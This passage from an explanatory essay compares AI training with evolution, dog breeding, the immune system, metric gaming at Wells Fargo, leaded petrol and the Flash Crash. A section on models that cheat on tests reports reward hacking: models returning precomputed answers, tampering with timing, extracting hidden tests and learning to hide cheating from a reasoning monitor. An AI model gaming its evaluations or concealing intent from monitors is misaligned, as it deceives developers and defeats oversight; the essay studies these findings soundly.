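Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent works differently from evolution, but they draw the opposite conclusion. According to the book's supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to specify an entire brain. It had no room for full instructions on faking friendship, so genes that made people truly friendly were a simple way to make them seem like good friends. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns in a network, so the network can learn to sound friendly without being friendly.

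This reply is reasonable, but it weakens their argument about squirrels. Squirrels have a crude urge because evolution could not easily give them the concept of winter. If gradient descent can store far more than a genome, AI systems have less need for crude urges. The reply does not affect the worry that training examples fit more than one goal, which is the stronger part of their case.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a critique of the book, points out that no dog's genome contains the concept of what people want from a dog, whereas a language model can readily produce a list. The essay concedes that a model may have the concept without being motivated by it, but still considers dog breeding a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders and AI developers both choose the environment and decide what to reward. Dogs have lower baseline levels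 of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

That is mildly encouraging. But the essay also imagines superintelligent dogs that replace us with better owners, and an advanced AI might understand its training in a way that dogs have never understood the breeding programme.

Human evolution is only one case, which is enough to show that selecting for a result can produce a mind that wants something else, but it is a poor guide to how often this will happen in AI. Experiments like the one with the coin are better evidence of that because they involve gradient descent and a single learner, though the learners are very simple.

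### Would competition breed selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety considers selection among AI systems, however each one is trained. He argues that natural selection operates on anything that competes and varies, and that it usually favours selfish species over those that are altruistic towards other species. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits.

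"Selfish" has a broad meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies it to any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. An AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems counts as selfish, even if it does not want power.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. They object that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Hendrycks's premises require only selection in this broad sense, but his conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses what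 survives.

Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a typical Darwinian process, small undirected changes pass from parents to offspring. AI engineers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes, sometimes start from scratch, and borrow ideas from rivals, as firms do. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations. The breeder's equation from the discussion of firms, *R* = *h*²*S*, also shows that copying alone gives selection nothing to act on. Exact copies of an AI system inherit all of its advantages, so *h*² is 1, but if every system is an exact copy, none has an advantage over the others, so *S* is zero. Selection needs new variation, which at present comes mostly from engineers.

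A selfish AI system could pretend to be tame, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this can't explain where the selfishness came from, because the system would already have to be selfish to pretend. Ofria's organisms are a partial counterexample. They evolved to pass his test without wanting anything, because competition favored fast replication while the test removed only the organisms that replicated fast during it. The result might be similar if the market rewarded a harmful trait in AI and developers removed only the systems that displayed it in tests. Boudry and Friederich would reply that the trait must build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and Ofria eventually did both.

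Breeding can also have results that no breeder wanted. People bred English bulldogs for flat faces, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe. An AI company that keeps whichever chatbot people use most could end up with one that people find hard to give up. Such a chatbot would be selfish in Hendrycks's broad sense, even though people did all the selecting. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition between companies can have outcomes nobody intended, and that a domesticated AI system may be dangerous, for instance if an army selects it for killing. Their argument is therefore stronger against the idea that AI will evolve a drive to survive than against the idea that it will gain influence by giving customers what they want.

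Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about "feral" AI, which copies itself without human supervision. If such systems varied and competed for money and computing time, selection would favour those best at surviving and getting rid of competitors. But they think intelligent systems might instead plan their own successors, and the outcome would then depend on those systems' goals.

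## How does an immune system recognise what it has never met?

Natural selection adapts a species over many generations, but a person who catches a new virus may have only a week or two to fight it off. Human genes can't contain a ready-made defence against every germ. Yet in the early twentieth century the physician Karl Landsteiner showed that animals can make antibodies even against artificial chemicals attached to proteins. They do this through selection among their own white blood cells, which works much faster than natural selection among animals.

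These cells make up the adaptive immune system, which takes a few days to respond to a new infection. The innate immune system reacts sooner to features that many germs share. B cells make antibodies. Some T cells kill infected cells, and others help the rest of the system respond. Each cell carries many copies of a single receptor, a protein that binds to molecules of a certain shape. Most T cells' receptors bind only to short protein fragments that other cells display on their surfaces.

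### Receptors made at random

Each new cell makes its receptor by joining randomly chosen gene segments, because the genome has no room for a separate gene for every receptor. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) report in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* that one half of a typical T cell receptor combines one of 45 V segments with one of 50 J segments, which allows 2,250 combinations. The other half combines one of 48 V, one of 2 D and one of 13 J segments, which allows 1,248. Pairing the two halves allows about 2.8 million receptors.

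The cell also deletes and inserts random DNA letters where the segments meet. This raises the maximum to about 7.7 × 10^46 possible DNA sequences, though many produce the same protein or none that works. Estimates depend heavily on the method, and *Modeling TCR-Epitope Recognition Specificity* cites figures from 10^16 to 10^60. A person has fewer than 10^12 T cells, so each body contains only a tiny fraction of the possible receptors. Sodi and colleagues conclude that an adult has at least 100 million different receptors among the T cells that have not yet met a target.

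That sample is large enough because receptors are not very selective. In experiments, between 0.1 and 500 of every million such T cells respond to a given protein fragment. If one receptor in a million binds to a new fragment, a person with 100 million receptors will have about 100 that do. At 0.1 in a million, the person will have about ten, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000 if receptors bind independently. The chance of having none may be higher for fragments that haven't been studied, because researchers probably prefer to study those that provoke a response.

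### Removal, multiplication and mutation

Many random receptors bind to the body's own proteins, which makes the T cells that carry them dangerous. Most of these cells die in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone where T cells mature. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025), a background paper on that year's prize in Physiology or Medicine, explains that a gene called AIRE makes some thymus cells produce proteins otherwise found only in particular tissues. T cells that bind strongly to these proteins die, and the others enter the bloodstream.

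When an infection starts, the few cells whose receptors bind to the invader multiply. A cell that divides 15 times leaves about 33,000 descendants, all with the same receptor. The immunologist Macfarlane Burnet proposed this mechanism, called clonal selection, in 1957.

B cells also mutate their receptors as they multiply. *Understanding repertoire sequencing data through a multiscale computational model* puts the rate at one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per cell division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The relevant part of the gene for an antibody's larger chain has about 400 letters, so about a third of divisions change it. Most changes are useless or harmful. *Moving the needle*, a model of vaccination that uses a lower mutation rate, assumes that about half of the cells that mutate get a lethal mutation, 30% get one with no effect and 20% bind differently. The B cells that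 bind best receive more help from T cells and divide more. After many rounds, the antibodies bind far more tightly than the original ones.

A high mutation rate can also ruin a good antibody. A successful B cell may divide several times in quick succession without selection in between. At 0.4 mutations per division, fewer than 2% of its descendants would still have the original chain after ten divisions. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* found that, in mice, B cells mostly stop mutating during these bursts.

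The resulting antibodies are good but not necessarily the best possible. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* found that how easily a piece of DNA mutates is a much better predictor of which mutations become common than how much they improve binding.

Most of the cells die after the infection, but some survive for years as memory cells. These far outnumber the few cells that first bound to the invader, so the body responds faster the next time. Vaccines produce memory cells without the disease.

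No cell in this process represents the body's health. A B cell multiplies if its receptor binds to a target and T cells give it the right signals, even if the target is harmless pollen. The system as a whole is goal-directed, but it has no internal measure of whether the person is getting better.

### How the body restrains the cells that escape

The thymus destroys T cells that react to the body, but some escape. For many years immunologists believed this destruction was the body's only protection against such cells, despite evidence of a second mechanism. In 1969 two Japanese researchers removed the thymus from three-day-old mice, and the mice developed autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. This was hard to explain if the thymus only produced T cells and destroyed the dangerous ones.

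Shimon Sakaguchi found the explanation in 1995. He took helper T cells from healthy mice, removed those with a molecule called CD25 on their surface, and injected the rest into mice that had no T cells. The mice developed autoimmune diseases of the thyroid, stomach and other organs. Mice that were given the missing cells soon after the injection stayed healthy. The cells with CD25 were regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. Most come from the thymus, so the mice in the 1969 experiment had probably lost their thymus before it had supplied enough of them.

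Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell studied the problem in a strain of mice whose males die of autoimmune disease. They narrowed the cause down to about 20 genes and found two extra DNA letters in the last one they examined. They named this gene Foxp3. Boys with a faulty version of the human gene develop an autoimmune disease that is fatal without a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. In 2003 Sakaguchi's group showed that adding Foxp3 to ordinary helper T cells turns them into regulatory T cells. Sakaguchi, Brunkow and Ramsdell shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

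Regulatory T cells restrain their neighbours by touching them, releasing suppressive signals and absorbing a growth factor that other T cells need, but they don't represent the body's health either.

Regulatory T cells may also explain why the thymus does not need to remove every T cell that reacts to the body's own proteins. If it did, people would lack receptors for any germ whose proteins resemble their own, and Karolinska Institutet (2025) notes that many microbes have developed such similarities as camouflage. Sodi and colleagues find surprisingly little evidence of gaps like this. They think regulatory T cells limit the harm from cells that escape removal, perhaps together with "quorum sensing", in which T cells respond only if enough cells with the same target react together.

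### Does the immune system respond to what is foreign or to what is dangerous?

In the traditional account, the immune system learns early in life to tolerate the body ("self") and attack whatever is foreign ("non-self"). The immunologist Polly Matzinger, in *The Real Function of the Immune System*, argues that this account fails because the body keeps changing. Women who breastfeed for the first time produce large amounts of milk proteins that were absent when their immune systems developed, yet their bodies don't attack the breast. Most people also tolerate food, which is foreign.

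In Polly Matzinger's "danger model", the immune system responds to signs of damage. A resting T cell needs two signals to become active. The first comes from its receptor when it binds to a protein fragment. The second comes only from specialised cells, after nearby tissue has been stressed or has died abnormally. A T cell that gets the first signal without the second dies. T cells that bind to milk proteins die because healthy breast tissue doesn't trigger the second signal. When a virus bursts skin cells, the damage does trigger it, and T cells that bind to the virus multiply.

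The alarm also activates some T cells that bind to normal skin. Matzinger answers that these cells spread through the body, meet healthy skin that provides no second signal, and die.

Transplants are a problem for her model. She attributes rejection partly to damage during surgery, but in *Vigorous Allograft Rejection in the Absence of Danger* (2000), Adam Bingaman and colleagues let transplants heal in mice that lacked T cells before giving the mice T cells. The mice still rejected the transplants.

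Immunologists widely accept that T cells need a second signal. They disagree about how much of that signal comes from damage rather than from features typical of germs. The danger model may therefore correctly explain why the body tolerates milk, even if danger isn't the main thing the immune system responds to. If the body relied on damage alone, it could adjust to harmless change, but it couldn't act until harm had begun.

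### Six volunteers and a very small dose

An immune system can miss invaders or attack the body it protects, and reducing one risk often increases the other. T cells carry a molecule called CTLA-4 that restrains them. Drugs that block it help some patients' T cells destroy tumours, but often inflame the gut or skin. Autoimmune disease is common even without such drugs. In a 2023 study of the health records of 22 million people in Britain, Nathalie Conrad and colleagues found that about one in ten had at least one of 19 autoimmune diseases.

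A drug trial in London in March 2006 showed how violently the immune system can react. Six healthy young men received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates T cells through CD28, the molecule that normally receives the second signal. It could activate T cells even when their receptors had bound to nothing. In animals, it had mainly multiplied helper cells, particularly regulatory ones, without detectable harm.

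*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that each man received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a ten-millionth of his body weight. Within 90 minutes, all six had widespread inflammation. Active immune cells release cytokines, proteins that can activate more immune cells, which release more cytokines. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, but one spent 21 days in intensive care.

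The dose weighed only eight milligrams, but it contained about 3 × 10^16 antibody molecules, or some 70,000 for every T cell in the body. The drug could therefore act on a large share of the T cells at once, and it bypassed the safeguard that normally keeps most of them at rest.

Müller, van den Brandt and colleagues later gave rats a similar antibody, which strongly activated their T cells but caused no comparable cytokine storm. Rats are far more like people than an immune system is like an AI system, yet someone who relied on rats would have reached the wrong conclusion about people. Tests on human cells could have predicted the human reaction better. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reports that human white blood cells release large amounts of cytokines in the laboratory if researchers first fix the drug to a surface.

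### An immune system for computer files

In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues used the thymus as a model for detecting computer viruses. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls this the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

Their program cuts a file into strings of equal length and generates random strings of the same length. It discards any random string that matches part of the file and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches part of the file, the file has changed.

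Two strings match if they agree in enough neighbouring positions. Suppose the file is 1011 0111 0011 0000 and two positions are enough. The program discards the candidate 1100, because it ends in two zeros, as 0000 does. It keeps 1101 as a detector, because it matches none of the four strings. If a virus then changes 0000 to 0100, 1101 matches the new string, because both have "10" in the middle, and this raises the alarm.

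If each detector has a 0.01 chance of matching a random string, *n* detectors all miss it with probability 0.99^*n*. About 300 detectors reduce this to 5%. But a candidate also has to avoid matching any of the protected strings. With 100 of them, it does so with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the program must generate about 820 candidates to obtain 300 detectors. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the file, unless the detectors become more selective:

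| Protected strings | Chance that a detector matches a random string | Detectors for a 5% miss rate | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 300 | 820 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 300 | 7 million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 8,100 |

The same arithmetic shows why the body needs regulatory T cells. Suppose the program chooses its detectors using only 90 of the 100 protected strings. Each detector then has about a 10% chance of matching at least one of the other ten, so about 29 of the 300 would raise false alarms. Similarly, a thymus that fails to display some of the body's proteins lets through T cells that can react to those proteins. Regulatory T cells help restrain them, but the program has no equivalent for its faulty detectors.

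Forrest and colleagues tested the method on a simple virus called Timid, which adds 300 bytes to a program. Two detectors caught it 73% of the time, and ten caught it in all 100 trials. Small changes were harder to catch. When the researchers altered a single instruction in another program, 50 detectors caught the change only 38% of the time.

The 5% miss rate applies to random changes, but virus writers choose their changes deliberately. Forrest and colleagues point out that a virus made entirely from pieces of the original file would escape every detector. They propose cutting the file into pieces of a different length at each site, so that few pieces would escape detection everywhere. Similarly, different people's cells display different fragments of the same protein.

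### Competence without understanding

Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for systems that do something well without knowing what they are doing. His main examples were evolution and computers, but the phrase fits the immune system too. In 1986 Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and Alan Perelson compared the immune system with a machine-learning program.

The immune system copes with new problems without understanding them. Its B cells produce effective antibodies even against chemicals that no animal had ever encountered. So if an AI system lacks understanding, that alone does not show that it will fail on unfamiliar problems.

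But the immune system's method works only for certain problems. It makes a huge variety of receptors in advance, and 100 million are enough because each binds to many targets. It can also quickly detect whether a receptor binds. Nobody could prove a difficult theorem by storing 100 million random proofs, since almost certainly none would be close enough to improve. The immune system is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could do mathematics or plan a war without understanding, and it is no evidence about whether present AI systems understand anything.

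### Defending networks and societies

Forrest and colleagues proposed the immune system as a model for protecting computers, as did Jeffrey Kephart of IBM in the same year. Eric Drexler had already applied the idea to whole societies in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he proposed automatic defences that would act somewhat like white blood cells against dangerous molecular machines that copy themselves. People could build similar defences against the "feral" AI that Boudry and Friederich discuss.

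The most useful lesson for such a defence is probably to vary the detectors from site to site. If every site uses the same ones, an attacker who gets past one site's detectors can get past them all. Identical defences can also fail together without any attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, much as an immune system harms the body it should protect in an autoimmune disease.

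Variety helps less against an attacker that can adapt. Germs adapt through random mutation, which is how influenza changes its surface proteins from year to year. A capable AI system might instead obtain a copy of the detection software and test thousands of disguises in private before attacking. It might also finish in minutes, while the adaptive immune system takes days to respond to something new.

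The body can also tolerate losses that a society can't. Suppose ten hospitals each run 30 of Forrest's detectors instead of 300, with no two detectors alike. Each hospital misses a random intrusion 74% of the time, but if the intruder tries all ten, there is only a 5% chance that they all miss it, the same as for a single hospital with 300 detectors. Yet on average the intruder enters more than seven hospitals undetected. A body can tolerate the equivalent, because it replaces hundreds of billions of cells a day and its own T cells kill infected ones. Patients can't be replaced, so each hospital would need a reliable defence of its own.

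## Why do these systems produce results that nobody wanted?

A bank, an oil refinery or a stock market can do serious harm while working more or less as usual, much like an immune system that attacks its own body. Sometimes people improve a number instead of the thing it measures. Sometimes the harm falls on people whose losses the decision-maker doesn't count. Sometimes each part of a system responds sensibly, but the responses trigger one another and together cause harm. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

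### The arithmetic of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader claim that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, tends to stop tracking it once the proxy becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that using an indicator to make decisions also corrupts the activity it is supposed to monitor. If a government judges schools by test scores, the scores become less informative, and teachers may also stop teaching whatever isn't on the test.

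Statistics alone explains part of Goodhart's law. Suppose a company tests job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus an independent error, such as luck on the day. Ability and error both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts for half of a given score on average, so an applicant who scores 4 has an expected ability of only 2.

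In general, the expected ability is the score multiplied by Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error has four times the variance of ability, a score of 4 implies an expected ability of 0.8. The breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, has the same form, with *h*² in place of the variance ratio.

The company will be disappointed by the people it hires, but the test still helps, because an ability of 2 is far above average. If there is a rare way to score well without any ability, however, searching harder for a high score can make the result much worse. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 has stolen the answers and scores 20. If the company hires the top scorer out of 100 applicants, it will almost never hire a cheat, and the expected ability is about 1.8. If it hires the top scorer out of 100,000, it will almost certainly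 hire a cheat, whose expected ability is zero.

### Accounts that customers never asked for

Cheating became common at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, because employees could learn how to do it. The bank told investors that it sold customers what they needed, and as evidence it published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of its products per household. The chief executive, John Stumpf, wanted eight per household, and explained in the 2010 annual report that eight rhymed with "great". The metric is a reasonable proxy for meeting customers' needs if people take a fifth product because the first four served them well.

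In 2020 the bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* that managers had judged everyone from tellers to regional executives partly by how many products they sold, and had raised the sales plans nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the bank thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling things that customers wanted. Thousands of employees cheated, which people at the bank called "gaming". For example, they forged signatures and opened accounts in customers' names.

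Some of the bank's rules required more than an open account, but employees found ways to fake the rest. A new account might earn credit only if it contained money, so they moved money into it from the customer's other accounts. A bill-payment service earned credit only after a payment, so they encouraged customers to make token payments. Some changed customers' contact details, which kept the customers from receiving satisfaction surveys. False accounts also raised the next year's targets, because managers added growth to the previous total and rarely removed the false accounts from it.

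The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) reports Wells Fargo's own analysis of the period from May 2011 to July 2015. Employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. These brought in about $2.4 million in fees, or little more than a dollar each. The bank's penalties in 2016 came to $185 million, of which $100 million went to the Bureau, $35 million to another federal regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil*. By then it had also dismissed more than 5,300 employees, almost all of them from branches.

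Customers and shareholders both lost, although people inside the bank saw the problem coming. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004, and regional executives later complained regularly that the targets were too high. The head of the retail bank, whose pay depended partly on growth in the cross-sell metric, refused to change the sales model fundamentally. Wells Fargo fits the argument in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) that people often fail to restrain companies because their pay gives them the same objective as the company.

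### Models that cheat on tests

In AI, "reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Karl Sims's simulated creatures did this by falling over instead of walking. Language models now do it in more elaborate ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Sydney Von Arx, Lawrence Chan and Elizabeth Barnes, 2025) describes a test that asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a program run faster. The testing program had already computed the correct answer to check o3's result. The model found that answer, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of tasks and in less than 1% at another, probably because it could read the scoring code only in the first set.

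Punishing a model for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read the written reasoning of a model in training and flag any plan to cheat. This caught most of the cheating. But when they penalised the first model for flagged reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plans.

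Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

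| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The usual method isn't clearly right either, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR regards none of the three estimates as robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it judges that the model is not far ahead of the best existing models.

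METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI would then probably notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model might have learned to evade detection. This sounds perverse, but it follows from Baker's result. The amount of cheating that developers detect is itself a proxy, and training can push it down without reducing the cheating. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.)

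### Why some proxies last

Some proxies work for generations. A pension office can usually trust a birth certificate as proof of age because someone else filled it in decades before the claimant had any reason to lie. Wells Fargo's sales records were less reliable because the people who gained from a sale also recorded it.

Another durable proxy is the octane number, which measures how well petrol resists "knocking". Knocking occurs when some of the fuel ignites by itself, and it may damage the engine. Since about 1930, laboratories have measured octane numbers by burning fuel in a standard test engine. Refiners have competed over the numbers ever since, yet high-octane petrol still resists knocking. The test is so similar to ordinary use that the practical way to raise the number is to make petrol that knocks less.

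A proxy is likely to remain reliable if the easiest way to raise it is to supply what it is meant to measure. That can change when someone finds an easier way. Emissions tests for diesel cars looked fairly reliable until 2015, when American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to run cleanly only during tests. Charles Ofria's digital organisms had already evolved a similar ability to behave differently during tests.

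### What the octane number left out

A proxy can also be accurate while the product does great harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead, a cheap additive, stops petrol from knocking. Leaded petrol's high octane number was accurate, but exhaust fumes spread the lead through the air, and it damaged children's brains. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

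Suppose lead saves a driver 2 cents a gallon and does 6 cents of harm to the people of a city. The driver gets the whole saving but only a tiny share of the harm, so leaded petrol is the better buy for that driver. If every driver buys it, each saves 2 cents a gallon but suffers, on average, 6 cents of harm from everyone's exhaust. A single driver can't prevent this by switching to unleaded.

Better information solves the problem only if it changes what people have to pay or are allowed to do. People already knew lead was poisonous. In 1924 several workers died while making the lead additive for gasoline, and its producer suspended sales. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

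The first big change came from efforts to reduce smog. American carmakers fitted most new cars with catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Lead ruins these, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited the lead in other petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, broadly in step with the amount used in petrol. This was strong evidence that much of the lead in people's bodies came from cars.

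From 1982, refiners that used less lead than the limit could sell their unused allowance to other refiners. Each gram of lead then cost a refiner money, even within the limit, because it could have sold the right to use that gram. Nobody at the refinery had to care more about children's health for this to work. In 1985 the EPA cut the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, which it estimated would cost about $600 million in the following year and bring benefits more than twice as large. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

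There is less evidence of AI systems causing externalities separate from those of the companies using them, but the design problem is similar. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that chooses which advert to show. It lists the possible adverts and, as a company's compliance officer would, removes any that would be illegal, such as gambling adverts aimed at minors. It then picks the most profitable of the rest.

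This filter would be useful, but it would catch only harms that lawmakers have already recognised. Leaded petrol, for example, was legal in America for about 70 years. Holtman also points out that if a company's business model conflicts with what people need, its AI will hardly serve them better. People who want change may then have to target the business model or the market regulator instead of the AI.

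### The $23 million book about flies

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that this seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. Each strategy makes sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% every round. The higher price passed $23 million before somebody intervened.

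Much larger sums were at stake in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the official report by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Share prices had already fallen amid worries about European debt, and there were fewer offers to buy than in the morning. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Press reports widely named Waddell & Reed as the seller. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports the firm's reply that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

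The seller used a program that was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This can work on a calm day, when heavy trading often means that many people want to buy. High-frequency traders, who use programs to trade extremely fast and avoid holding many contracts for long, probably bought much of the first batch. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41, sold about 2,000 of them. Other firms bought E-Minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market. All this trading raised the volume, so the seller's program sold faster.

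A simplified calculation shows how the program's sales could keep growing. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells stays with its first buyer, the program settles at about 990 sales a minute. If each contract then changes hands five more times, it settles at about 1,960. If each changes hands eleven more times, every contract the program sells adds 12 to the volume and therefore about 1.08 to its sales in the next minute. The program then sells faster every minute, even if everyone else's trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute.

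In the real market, the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, and the price fell by another 1.7%. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. According to a letter published by the SEC, nearly half of the drop in the last half-second took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level.

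At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. In an earlier sale, the same fund had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, but this sale took about 20 minutes.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far. This protected each firm, but so many withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. Sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny at which nobody expects to trade. The SEC reported that more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments before. The exchanges later cancelled trades at such prices.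 Even shares in Procter & Gamble, one of America's largest companies, fell by about 36%, according to testimony published by the SEC. By about 3 pm, most prices had returned to normal.

The official report did not settle what caused the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to push prices down by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed is disputed, but the feedback among the other traders would have mattered whatever set off the crash.

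### Which of these problems need a goal?

A feedback loop needs only parts that respond to one another, so it can produce a result that none of them aimed for. This happened in the stock market crash and with the cytokines in the London drug trial. Teams of AI agents might similarly drop ethical constraints even if no agent set out to.

Externalities can also arise without anyone pursuing a goal. For example, a household that burns coal out of habit makes its neighbours cough. But goal-directed companies can make externalities much harder to remove, because these companies look for more costs to pass on to others and lobby against laws that would stop them.

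A system games a proxy only if something pushes it towards a high score, whether deliberate choice or selection. The system doesn't need to represent the score, as Ofria's organisms show. A more capable system can usually find more ways to game the proxy, but it may also need to do so less often, because it can do more of the tasks as intended.

These differences affect which remedies work. After the Flash Crash, the SEC began halting trading in many shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. It also banned stub quotes (InvestmentNews, *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses*). Neither rule required traders to change what they wanted. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credits the exchange's five-second pause with starting the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulators also thought the pause helped. The pause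 stopped everyone on the exchange at once, which gave buyers time to come back. The dealers' separate pauses made things worse, because buyers left while orders to sell kept arriving.

A pause in sales would have done little about the harm from leaded petrol, which would have resumed when sales did. The people making the decisions had to be made to take that harm into account, through a price on it or a legal limit.

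Adding conditions to a proxy may only delay the problem if the same people can fake those too. Wells Fargo dropped its product sales targets in 2016. AI developers can't simply do the same, because training needs some measure of success. But they can keep some checks out of training, so that training doesn't reward a model for learning to beat them. METR praises OpenAI for not training against its models' written reasoning, which leaves that reasoning more useful for catching a model that cheats.

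## Does the record of corporations make advanced AI look safer or more dangerous?

Wells Fargo and the makers of leaded petrol did great harm in pursuit of profit, but governments eventually stopped them, and few people would want to live without companies. Writers on AI have drawn opposite conclusions from such histories. If companies are a kind of AI, they may show how badly a machine with the wrong goal behaves, or that humanity can live with such machines.

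### Corporations as "slow AI"

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' conference in Leipzig in December 2017 that artificial intelligence had been around for centuries in the form of corporations, which he called "very old, very slow AI's". He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people register a company for a fee instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

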